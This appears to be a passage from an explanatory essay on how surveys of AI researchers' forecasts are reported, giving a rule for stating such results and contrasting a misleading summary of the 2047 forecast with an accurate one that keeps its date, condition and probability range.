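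It has clearly become easier to voice worries about AI, but surveys are only one possible reason. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A signed statement may do this more forcefully than an anonymous survey, although it doesn't show how many people disagree or keep quiet. AI systems have also become far more capable, which gives researchers a reason to speak up whatever their colleagues think. Nobody can separate the surveys' contribution from everything else, as with ChatGPT's effect on the dates.

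### A rule for stating a result

Anyone who uses a survey to show what the field thinks should state who answered, when, what they were asked and how widely their answers varied. Leaving out any of these can change what readers think researchers believe.

Small errors in press coverage matter too. The survey's 5% figure for human extinction is a median, but IFLScience calls it a mean. The mean answer to the survey's main question about bad outcomes was nearly twice as high. The date for a 10% chance of machines outperforming people had moved two years earlier since the previous survey, from 2029 to 2027, but TIME reported that it had moved a decade.

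This sentence breaks the rule:

*AI researchers predict that machines will outperform humans at everything by 2047.*

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an average forecast, from a 2023 survey, of a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047 if nothing seriously disrupted science. The summary "AI researchers say machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047" presents that average as a shared prediction and the even odds as a certainty. It also leaves out the survey's date, the condition about science, and the fact that the question was about what machines could do.

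This one follows it:

*In October 2023, 1,714 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers if nothing seriously disrupted science, and their averaged answers gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110.*

A newspaper might want to shorten the full statement of the result. It can cut the number of respondents first, because a large sample makes the date look more reliable than it is. The 20% and 80% dates should stay, since they show that 2047 is the middle of a very wide range. If there is room for another clause, the most useful addition is that researchers asked about every occupation, instead of every task, gave 2116.
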